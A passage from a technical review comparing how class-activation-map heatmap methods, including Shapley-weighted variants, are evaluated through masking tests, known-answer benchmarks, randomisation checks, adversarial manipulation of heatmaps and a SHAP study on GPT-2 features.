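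LIFT-CAM was also tested on a system that answers questions about pictures, where its Average Drop was 14.14%, compared with 16.71% for Grad-CAM. Its Average Drop in Deletion was slightly higher than Grad-CAM's (9.58% against 9.09%).

### Four scores for the same method

Shap-CAM, Zheng and colleagues' method, which treats positions as players, also did better than its competitors. On 2,000 random ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, its Average Drop was 28.0%, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. On 5,011 pictures from PASCAL VOC, the figures were 13.2%, 15.6%, 19.5% and 28.5%, in the same order. Score-CAM, which doesn't use Shapley values, achieves most of the same improvement over Grad-CAM.

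Shap-CAM's 28.0% and SHAP-CAM's 27.48% come from different tests, so we can't conclude from their similarity that the choice of players hardly matters. Zheng and colleagues limited the number of positive pixels in each heatmap before they masked the picture, so their masks covered more.

Grad-CAM shows how large such differences can be. All four of these results are for VGG-16 on ImageNet:

| Source | Pictures | Average Drop of Grad-CAM (%) |
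|---|---|---|
| Cai | 50,000 | 22.67 |
| Jung and Oh | 1,000 | 31.89 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2,000 | 47.8 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 66.42 |

The highest and lowest figures both come from the complete ImageNet validation set, so an unlucky sample cannot explain the gap. The choice of target layer may explain much of it. Poppi and colleagues took the maps from the last convolution, and Cai took them after the ReLU that follows. When Cai moved the target layer back to the convolution, the Average Drop rose from 22.44% to 67.26% for Grad-CAM++ and from 25.07% to 73.26% for HiResCAM. These increases of more than 40 points are many times the gap between most rival methods within one paper. Random weights scored 74.95% at the convolution.

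The test protocols also differ in other details. Cai explains the class the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong, and uses ReST as the payoff. In the Average Drop in Deletion, Cai counts a rise in probability as zero, while Jung and Oh let it lower the average. Because protocols vary, Eshghi and colleagues compare numbers in their review only where papers share a protocol or state it clearly.

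### Fake-CAM and the combined score

Poppi and colleagues showed that a useless heatmap can easily score best on a masking test. Their Fake-CAM gives every pixel a heat of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. It doesn't depend on the network or the class. The masked picture is almost identical to the original, so the class probability hardly changes.

On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method. The probability rose for 45.51% of the pictures with Fake-CAM and for 24.75% with Score-CAM. Fake-CAM also had a better insertion area than Grad-CAM (35.70% against 19.56%), although nearly all its pixels are tied, so their order is arbitrary. Its deletion area was worse than Grad-CAM's (32.87% against 11.12%).

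To penalise such heatmaps, Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other quantities. Coherency measures whether a method gives the same heatmap again when one applies it to the masked picture. It is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the total heat, expressed as a share of the maximum. The combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ]

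Score-CAM on VGG-16 has a coherency of 0.938, a complexity of 0.203 and an Average Drop of 0.261, which gives an ADCC of 0.817. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its terms is. One of those terms is 1 − complexity, and Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is practically zero.

ADCC would not catch every empty heatmap. A method that always draws the same bright disc in the middle of the picture, with a complexity of 0.2, would have perfect coherency because it would draw the same disc on the masked picture. Its ADCC would be higher than the 53.5% that Poppi and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 as long as its Average Drop stayed below 70%, which is quite likely because people usually put the subject of a photograph near the centre.

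The complexity term rewards small heatmaps even when the network used a large part of the scene. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had a better ADCC than Score-CAM (76.1% against 75.4%) despite a worse Average Drop (28.1% against 7.2%), because its complexity was lower (25.6% against 46.9%).

### A change of payoff and a change of method

Cai ran the largest comparison that includes a method designed around the Shapley value, with all 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set and twelve networks. The results for ResNet-18, in per cent, use maps from just before average pooling:

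| Method and payoff | Average Drop | Complexity | ADCC | Increase in Confidence | Average Drop in Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 71.15 | 20.24 | 45.36 | 6.64 | 19.55 |
| Grad-CAM, class score | 30.20 | 27.58 | 77.80 | 23.72 | 42.20 |
| Grad-CAM, ReST | 18.73 | 38.84 | 77.10 | 33.77 | 51.89 |
| ShapleyCAM, ReST | 18.71 | 38.68 | 77.22 | 33.92 | 51.90 |

(In Cai's separate comparison of payoffs, the row for Grad-CAM with ReST repeats ShapleyCAM's figures. The values above come from the main results.)

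The tests clearly distinguish Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM from random weights, but barely from each other. Their Increase in Confidence scores differ by 0.15 percentage points, or 75 out of 50,000 pictures. A small difference is expected because the two methods differ only by the softmax at this layer. ShapleyCAM had a slightly higher ADCC on all eight convolutional networks, but the improvement is too small to matter to someone looking at the heatmaps.

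Changing Grad-CAM's payoff from the class score to ReST lowered the Average Drop by more than 11 points, several hundred times the effect of switching from Grad-CAM to ShapleyCAM. The Shapley axioms don't specify which payoff to use.

However, the improvement may partly reflect larger heatmaps. With ReST, complexity rose from 27.58% to 38.84%, so the mask let more of the picture through, and ADCC, which penalises this, fell slightly. The size of the effect is also surprising, because the two payoffs give almost the same heatmap whenever the network is nearly certain. Cai suggests that the heatmaps for the class score and the class probability complement each other.

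The masking scores are less favourable on the Swin Transformers. At an early normalisation layer in the last block of the smallest model, Swin-T, ShapleyCAM had an ADCC of 40.63%, compared with 28.99% for Grad-CAM. The second-order correction therefore helped a great deal, but random weights scored higher than both methods, at 46.54%. Only GradCAM-E and ShapleyCAM-E beat random weights, with about 66% each.

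Cai does not trust those two results. Both methods set negative terms to zero before summing, and in the earlier example they highlighted a cat and a dog when the target class was an orchid. If Cai is right, the methods with the best combined scores on this network were the ones that explain the prediction least.

The experiments leave out Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM because those methods are slow. They also leave out LIFT-CAM, so they do not show how ShapleyCAM compares with weights that approximate the Shapley values of whole maps.

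### Masked pictures are unlike real photographs

A network trained only on ordinary photographs may react to a masked picture in unexpected ways. Its confidence may fall because evidence is missing, but also because of the black area or the artificial edge around it. The artificial coalitions in the Shapley game raise a similar problem, with activation maps in place of pixels.

A test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) replaces the pixels the heatmaps score highest with a fixed value in every training and test picture, then trains a new network on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Because the new network was trained on pictures with gaps, a loss of accuracy can't be explained by the gaps being unfamiliar. If accuracy falls sharply, the heatmaps must have marked pixels that carried information about the class.

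But the heatmaps were meant to explain the original network, and the new one may rely on different features. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their muzzles, and the heatmaps correctly highlight the muzzles. Once the muzzles are removed, the new network can learn to use the ears instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful heatmaps a poor score. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. A tall, narrow gap, for example, may be enough to identify a giraffe. The test also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training a new network for each method at each share of pixels removed.

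ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses the original network without changing or retraining it, and fills each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours to make the gaps less conspicuous. Large filled areas still look like blurs, which are rare in photographs. Li and colleagues used ROAD on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing the hottest 25%, 50% and 75% of the pixels. Their own method, DiffCAM, was competitive with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and others on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

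Jung and Oh, Zheng and colleagues, and Cai all used masking without retraining or such filling, so their results do not separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of the mask itself.

### Finding the object is a different task

Papers on CAM often report localisation scores alongside masking scores. Jung and Oh think it reasonable to expect a reliable heatmap to overlap the target object, and they measured the share of the heat that falls inside a box around it. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the share was 52.4% for LIFT-CAM, 51.9% for Ablation-CAM, 51.1% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM.

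Zheng and colleagues used the same measure on pictures with a single box and an object that covered at most half of the picture. On VGG-16, Shap-CAM scored 40.45%, and its three competitors scored between 39.95% and 40.16%. On ResNet-18, Shap-CAM scored 41.28%, and the competitors scored between 40.76% and 40.90%. Zheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that Shap-CAM's heatmaps contain less noise, but a lead of half a percentage point or less is weak evidence even for that.

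A method can score well on localisation but poorly on masking. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the best overlap with the object on two data sets, one of birds and one of pets. On the birds, however, its deletion area was 0.426, about 2.6 times the 0.164 of the paper's own method. This means Score-CAM did poorly at ranking the pixels by how much the network's output depended on them.

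A method can score well even on a masking test just by finding the object. Most ImageNet pictures have one main subject, and the network usually predicts that subject's class, so a method that highlights the most prominent thing in the picture, whatever the target class, will tend to preserve the class probability. This is why Cai excluded measures of overlap from the experiments but still found high scores that looked undeserved.

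One remedy is to compute the heatmap for a class to which the network assigns a low probability, as with the orchid. The usual measures work poorly here because they divide by the original probability. If masking raises that probability from 0.00001 to 0.00002, the picture counts as a full success for Increase in Confidence, although the probability is still close to zero.

### Exact Shapley weights in a 2026 comparison

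*DD-CAM* (2026) contains an unusually direct test of Shapley weights, although it does not present it as one. It compares CAM methods, including Ablation-CAM, on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Three of the networks it uses (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3) have a linear head after average pooling. For such a head, Ablation-CAM produces the same heatmap as the exact Shapley weights of the activation maps, and Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as the original CAM.

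The table gives averages over those three networks and over three networks with non-linear heads (VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19), in per cent:

| Method | Linear: Average Drop | Linear: Drop in Deletion | Linear: ADCC | VGG: Average Drop | VGG: Drop in Deletion | VGG: ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 13.9 | 38.7 | 80.9 | 16.1 | 54.2 | 78.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.3 | 38.2 | 80.1 | 19.1 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
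| Score-CAM | 16.5 | 35.6 | 79.4 | 16.8 | 52.2 | 77.4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 19.2 | 36.3 | 78.0 | 24.1 | 54.0 | 75.1 |

With linear heads, the exact Shapley weights score worse than Grad-CAM on all three measures, which fits the earlier argument that Shapley weighting counts the activations twice. But in Jung and Oh's ResNet-50 tests on ImageNet, LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM, with a lower Average Drop. The published results therefore conflict on whether Shapley weights help on networks where they are easy to compute exactly.

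The newer figures also warrant some caution. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should produce identical heatmaps on the networks with linear heads, and their averages for coherency, complexity and Average Drop in Deletion are the same. But *DD-CAM* reports an Increase in Confidence of 42.0% for Grad-CAM and 37.4% for XGrad-CAM. This unexplained gap of 4.6 points is larger than the 3.9 points by which Grad-CAM beats Ablation-CAM on Average Drop.

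On the VGG networks, as in 2021, Score-CAM does better than Ablation-CAM on Average Drop but worse on Average Drop in Deletion.

The winning method, DD-CAM, searches for a small set of activation maps that is enough to preserve the prediction. It switches off groups of maps and discards a group whenever the predicted class stays the same, until it can discard no more maps. It then weights each remaining map by how far the class score falls when that map is removed, much as Ablation-CAM does. Since the weighting is so similar, DD-CAM probably does better than Ablation-CAM mainly because of the maps it leaves out.

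DD-CAM's success shows that a method can score best on these tests without dividing the class score as the Shapley axioms require. On a linear head, a map that DD-CAM discards may well have raised the class score, in which case its Shapley value is positive, but DD-CAM gives it a weight of zero. DD-CAM's weights also lack local accuracy, because they always add up to 1, whatever the class score.

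HiResCAM, which gives the Shapley values of the position game under a first-order approximation, did well in tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. On 180 pictures from PASCAL VOC, it came first on every insertion and deletion measure, but its lead over their own method on insertion was not significant (p = 0.46). On 180 brain scans, their method had the largest insertion area, but its lead over HiResCAM (p = 0.04) was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

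Such checks are valuable because many differences between CAM methods are small. *CASE* (2025) measured the fall in confidence after removing the hottest pixels and found no significant difference between its own method and any competitor on a DenseNet or a ResNet. Large differences can also appear on only one kind of measure. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), ADAPT-CAM had a much lower Average Drop than its competitors on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, but its insertion and deletion areas were comparable to theirs.

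## Tests in which the right answer is known

If a heatmap gets an Average Drop of 20% in a masking test, nobody can say what a perfect heatmap of the same picture would have scored, or how much of the drop comes from the network's reaction to black areas. Researchers can avoid both problems by cutting a network's connections from part of the picture, so that this part cannot affect the output. Any heat in that part is an error. However, a heatmap that shows no heat there may still be wrong in the rest of the picture.

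### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained such a network. They removed the last max pooling step from VGG-16, so that the head received 256 maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the head's first layer, they held the learned parameters for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training on ImageNet. As an earlier section explained, this hides only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, from the network.

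The network still classifies well. The correct class is among its top five predictions for 87.0% of the validation pictures and is its top prediction for 66.5%, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without the zeros. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because the subjects of ImageNet pictures are usually in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The seam makes these pictures look unnatural, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for photographs of one animal on top of another and cropped the results to put the lower animal mostly in the strip.

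Their measure is the square root of the summed squares of the heat in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole picture, so it differs from the strip's share of the heat. A uniform heatmap would score 49 out of 100, because the strip covers 24% of the picture and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. A score of 21 means the strip holds about 4% of the squared heat.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
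|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method that gives each map a single weight highlighted parts of the picture that cannot affect the network's output. The scores have standard deviations of around 10 points across pictures for most methods, so the small gaps between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM mean little.

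Opti-CAM's result is a reason to be cautious about masking tests. Opti-CAM searches for the weights that make the heatmap work best as a mask, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it to reach a low Average Drop. It still put more heat in the blind strip than any other method except Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the head.

HiResCAM's zeros follow from its formula, because the gradient is zero in every cell that the head does not use. For the same reason, its heatmaps were blank over the lowest 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture cannot affect the network's output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version from 2025, gives the same results.

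### The theorem about untrained networks

The theorem in the same paper, which an earlier section described in words, concerns a small untrained network whose linear layer ignores the lower half of the maps. The numbers in its V filters, and the remaining ones in the linear layer, are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The maps have h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. For a cell (i, j), let m be the patch of pixels that the filters cover there, and ‖m‖ the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If V is greater than 20, then

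expected heat at (i, j) ≥ [ (V − 20) / √V ] · √( h′w′ / 16π ) · [ τ² / (hw) ] · ‖m‖

The right-hand side is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including those in the half that the network cannot use.

The proof first holds the filters fixed. Grad-CAM's weight for a map is then a sum of random numbers from the upper half of the linear layer, divided by the number of cells, so it is normally distributed with mean 0. The weighted sum of the maps at a given cell is also normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation s depends on how active the maps are there. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves an average of s/√(2π). The last step finds a lower bound for the average of s over all possible filters.

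Only the last step requires more than 20 filters. The exact expression before it is positive for any number of filters and is the same for two identical patches in different halves. Before training, Grad-CAM's average heat therefore contains no information about which half the network can use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the main limitation is the restriction to untrained networks. They cite research showing that some networks stay close to their initial state during training, but the experiment with the trained VGG-16 is better evidence that the problem persists after training.

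The proof also carries over to exact Shapley weights, although the paper does not work out this case. The maps in the small network do not interact, so a map's Shapley weight is the sum of its pooled activations in the upper half, each multiplied by its learned number. With the filters fixed, this sum is again normally distributed around 0. The expected heat in the unused half is therefore positive unless the patch or the whole upper half of the picture is black.

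### Would Shapley weights keep out of the strip?

The experiment on the trained network included neither LIFT-CAM nor sampled Shapley weights. The closest method it tested was Ablation-CAM. Jung and Oh compared Ablation-CAM's weights with Shapley weights on an ordinary VGG-16 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.972. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that Shapley weights would also score around 21.

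Shapley weights may put less heat in the ignored rows than Grad-CAM does, because a map that is active only in those rows never changes the class score and so has a Shapley weight of zero. Grad-CAM can still give that map a positive weight, because the gradient may be positive in the visible rows even though the map is inactive there. For example, suppose two maps each have one visible and one ignored cell, with values (2, 2) and (0, 5), and the head adds up the visible cells. The Shapley weights are 2 and 0, which gives a heatmap of (4, 4). Grad-CAM's weights are both 0.5, which gives (1, 3.5), with most of the heat in the ignored cell.

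Ablation-CAM has the same advantage, since removing the second map does not change the score, but it beat Grad-CAM by less than two points. The small gap may be partly due to the pictures, which show the same kind of animal in both parts. A map that responds to the animal's fur or ears will be active in both parts, so a positive weight highlights both in the heatmap. Shapley weights might do better on pictures with different things in the two parts. On a ResNet with maps from just before average pooling, the head uses every position, so the problem does not arise at that layer.

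*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same idea to grids of pictures. In two of its settings, DiFull and DiPart, the part of the head that classifies one picture is not connected to the others in the grid. Some methods still marked the disconnected pictures. The comparison includes Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, with 2,000 heatmaps per method in each setting.

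### Planted and removable parts

Researchers can also control the pictures instead of altering the network. If only one part of each picture predicts the label, a network with nearly perfect accuracy must be using that part. The network might also respond to other parts, so the right answer is less certain than when researchers cut the network's connections.

In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a 5-by-5-pixel marker in the corner of the picture as a shortcut. On test pictures with the marker, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the marker's square 100% of the time, compared with 96% for a map of pixel gradients. On pictures without the marker, the hottest point was still in that square 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for the gradient map.

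The textbook presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, which can reveal the shortcut even when its trigger is absent. That may be right, because if a network's output depends on a marker, the marker's absence affects the output too. But the same figures could come from a heatmap that tends to highlight that corner for some other reason. Comparing the class scores before and after a change to the empty corner would help distinguish the two explanations.

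*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is the best-known benchmark with removable parts. It has 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. Half of the training pictures have parts removed at random, and the network is trained to accept every species that fits the remaining parts. Removing a beak therefore produces a kind of picture the network was trained on, unlike covering the beak with a black rectangle.

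Hesse and colleagues measure correctness by removing one part at a time and recording how far the class score falls. They then compare the parts' ranking by score drop with their ranking by heat, and rescale the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on VGG-16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, or average rank correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 before rescaling. No combination of network and method exceeded 0.79, and Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of everything they tested.

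The low score on ResNet-50 is striking because Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly by position there, at least for maps from just before the pooling. An exact breakdown over a coarse grid can evidently be a poor guide to which small parts matter. The cells have large receptive fields, and enlarging the map spreads heat from one cell over several parts. The network also seems to contribute, since the other methods that rank the parts also did worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16.

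Hesse and colleagues did not test Shapley-weighted CAM methods. As with leave-one-out, their answer key may make both the beak and the tail look unimportant if either one is enough to identify a species. They acknowledge the simplifying assumption that each part acts separately. Five parts form only 32 coalitions, so anyone with the software could compute exact Shapley values for the parts from 32 drawings of each bird. These values would provide a good test of Shapley-weighted heatmaps, although the test would favour those heatmaps if the only other answer key were leave-one-out.

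Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) include Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, in a newer benchmark, described in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Wally?* picture books. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so a network cannot use the background to tell them apart. The researchers trained four networks, which were about 99% accurate, and therefore treat the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap.

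Heat on the background is very probably wrong in this set-up, but a heatmap that doesn't fill the shape's outline may still be faithful. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower because it covers only that corner.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the known answers mainly to judge the masking measures, which they applied to ten explanation methods. On both their own pictures and FunnyBirds, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answers of all the measures they examined. This weakens the evidence in the many CAM papers that rely on it, including those on Shapley weights. ROAD did much better, as did ARCC, a new version of the combined score ADCC that uses ROAD in place of Average Drop.

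The benchmark's published results do not include how well each method matched the shapes, so they do not show whether ShapleyCAM finds the right answer more often than the other methods. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, where the right answer is unknown, ShapleyCAM had the best ARCC of five CAM methods on VGG-11 (0.44) and a middling score on the other three networks. These heatmaps came from an early layer, where CAM methods usually do poorly.

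*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes three tasks in which a network must predict an angle from a 64 by 64 picture, and only the left half of the picture contains information about the angle. The paper's versions of HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, like the originals, produce the same heatmap when the network uses average pooling, so no test with a known answer could favour one over the other on such a network.

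### Randomising the network

A simpler check requires no special pictures. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

The first test replaces a trained network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

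Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed as the network deteriorated. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without a network.

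Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some measures than on others. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps for Inception-v3 by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, and Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Failing the randomisation test rules a method out for tasks such as debugging, but passing only shows that the heatmap depends on the network in some way. Grad-CAM passed, yet it highlights a strip of the image that cannot affect the network's output. Shapley-weighted heatmaps would almost certainly pass too, because randomising the head changes the payoffs and therefore the weights. But the activation maps stay the same until the randomisation reaches the target layer, so even arbitrary weights can produce a heatmap that highlights the object.

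The outcome also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the tests on specially built tasks. In one, each picture contains a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Its original failure may therefore have been due as much to the task as to the method.

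*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which explains images through games between regions, found that every method it compared passed the randomisation test when the whole network was randomised, so the test did not help to choose between them. Applied papers still use the test. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on recognising crop diseases from leaves, reports that its Grad-CAM heatmaps change after randomisation and concludes that they depend on the learned weights, which is as much as the test can support. Its masking evidence adds little, because the area under the insertion curve is 0.932 and 0.925 for its two CAM methods and 0.902 for a random order of pixels.

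### New heatmaps, same predictions

The randomisation tests change the network to see whether the heatmap changes too. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) tried the reverse, changing the heatmaps while keeping the predictions. They trained three ImageNet networks further with an added penalty that was low only if the heatmaps looked the way they wanted.

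One penalty moved the heat to the image's border, another removed it from the pixels that had been hottest, and a third shifted its centre as far as possible. The table shows how often each penalty changed Grad-CAM's heatmap enough to meet the preset threshold across 10,000 validation images, and the network's top-1 accuracy afterwards.

| Change to the heatmap | VGG-19: fooled / accuracy | ResNet-50: fooled / accuracy | DenseNet-121: fooled / accuracy |
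|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 72.4% | – / 76.1% | – / 74.4% |
| Heat moved to the frame | 89.2% / 71.5% | 97.3% / 74.2% | 81.8% / 73.7% |
| Hottest pixels cooled | 96.0% / 72.1% | 99.9% / 74.7% | 98.3% / 73.1% |
| Centre of heat moved | 81.0% / 70.6% | 67.3% / 74.7% | 72.7% / 72.4% |

Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations for two classes on pictures that contained both an African elephant and a fire engine. On ResNet-50 the swap succeeded for 76.0% of the elephant heatmaps and 87.5% of the fire engine ones, but it almost never worked on DenseNet-121.

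The new heatmaps would be correct if the extra training had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 manipulated to lower the heatmap values of the hottest pixels. Disturbing the pictures in the order given by the original heatmaps hurt the manipulated network about as much as the original one. Using the order from the new heatmaps hurt it less than a random order did. The manipulated network was therefore still using roughly the same regions, and its new heatmaps misidentified those regions. They report this comparison for only one manipulated network, and it relies on altered pictures, which raises the usual doubts about how a network reacts to them.

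Exact Shapley weights would not prevent this kind of deception. A ResNet could have an extra activation map that is strongly active along the frame of every picture, and a head that adds the map's average to every class score with the same large weight. This changes no prediction, as an earlier section explained, but the map adds a large amount to the target class's score in every coalition, so it gets a large Shapley weight and the heatmap highlights the frame. If the payoff were the class probability, the map would never change it and would get a weight of zero. This particular trick therefore works when the payoff is the class score, as in Jung and Oh, or includes it, as in Cai's ReST.

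Heo and colleagues found one method, SmoothGrad, that was harder to manipulate. It averages pixel gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, and manipulating it convincingly lowered the network's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Shapley values also average over many states of the network, so they might resist some manipulations better than a single gradient does, but nobody in this line of work has tested them.

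These results matter most when a network's supplier may want to hide what it relies on. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and who retrains it to look fair to a regulator. People who trained their own network, without a penalty on its heatmaps, have less reason to worry.

### Shapley values for features inside a language model

The most direct way to test a Shapley value for an internal part of a network is to change that part and see what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, an old language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026).

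The players come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Of the dictionary's 32,768 features, the main test used the 116 that were active in at least 5% of the sentences and that a simple classifier used to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

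Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP values for two such classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer. They then steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time, and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word. If SHAP values reliably indicate causal effects, features with large values should cause large changes, and the signs should match.

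| Rank correlation with the effect of steering | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Direction | −0.054 (not significant) | −0.157 (not significant) |

The correlations for size are weak but statistically significant. Those for direction are indistinguishable from zero, while the linear classifier's own learned weights reach a correlation of 0.410.

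The failure on direction has limited importance because it can be explained by how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values. They averaged over 2,000 sentences, with 100 other sentences from the same collection as the baseline. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its learned weight times the difference between its means in the two samples. That difference would approach zero as the samples grew, so its sign is mostly due to chance.

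SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem and are closer to what a heatmap uses. Over 100 sentences, counting only active features, their correlations with the effect of removing a feature were still low. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the other. For its size, the correlations were 0.202 and 0.077.

In another test, they edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP values ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted the sentence's only emotional word, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

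These figures do not transfer directly to the activation maps of an image classifier. The SHAP values explained a separate classifier, but the interventions acted on the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from the classifier using features that the language model does not. In Jung and Oh's game, the payoff is the network's own class score, and a map's Shapley value averages the effects of switching that map off. The baseline is also zero, whereas the language model test used values from other sentences. For image channels, Shapley values are therefore likely to correlate much more strongly with the effects of removing maps, and on a linear head they match those effects exactly.

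They also found that SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well on the classifier with a hidden layer, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, although all three predicted the effects of steering poorly. Agreement between methods is therefore limited evidence that they are accurate. The close match between LIFT-CAM's weights and the Shapley weights on VGG-16 shows that LIFT-CAM is a good approximation, but leaves open whether either set of weights produces a faithful heatmap.
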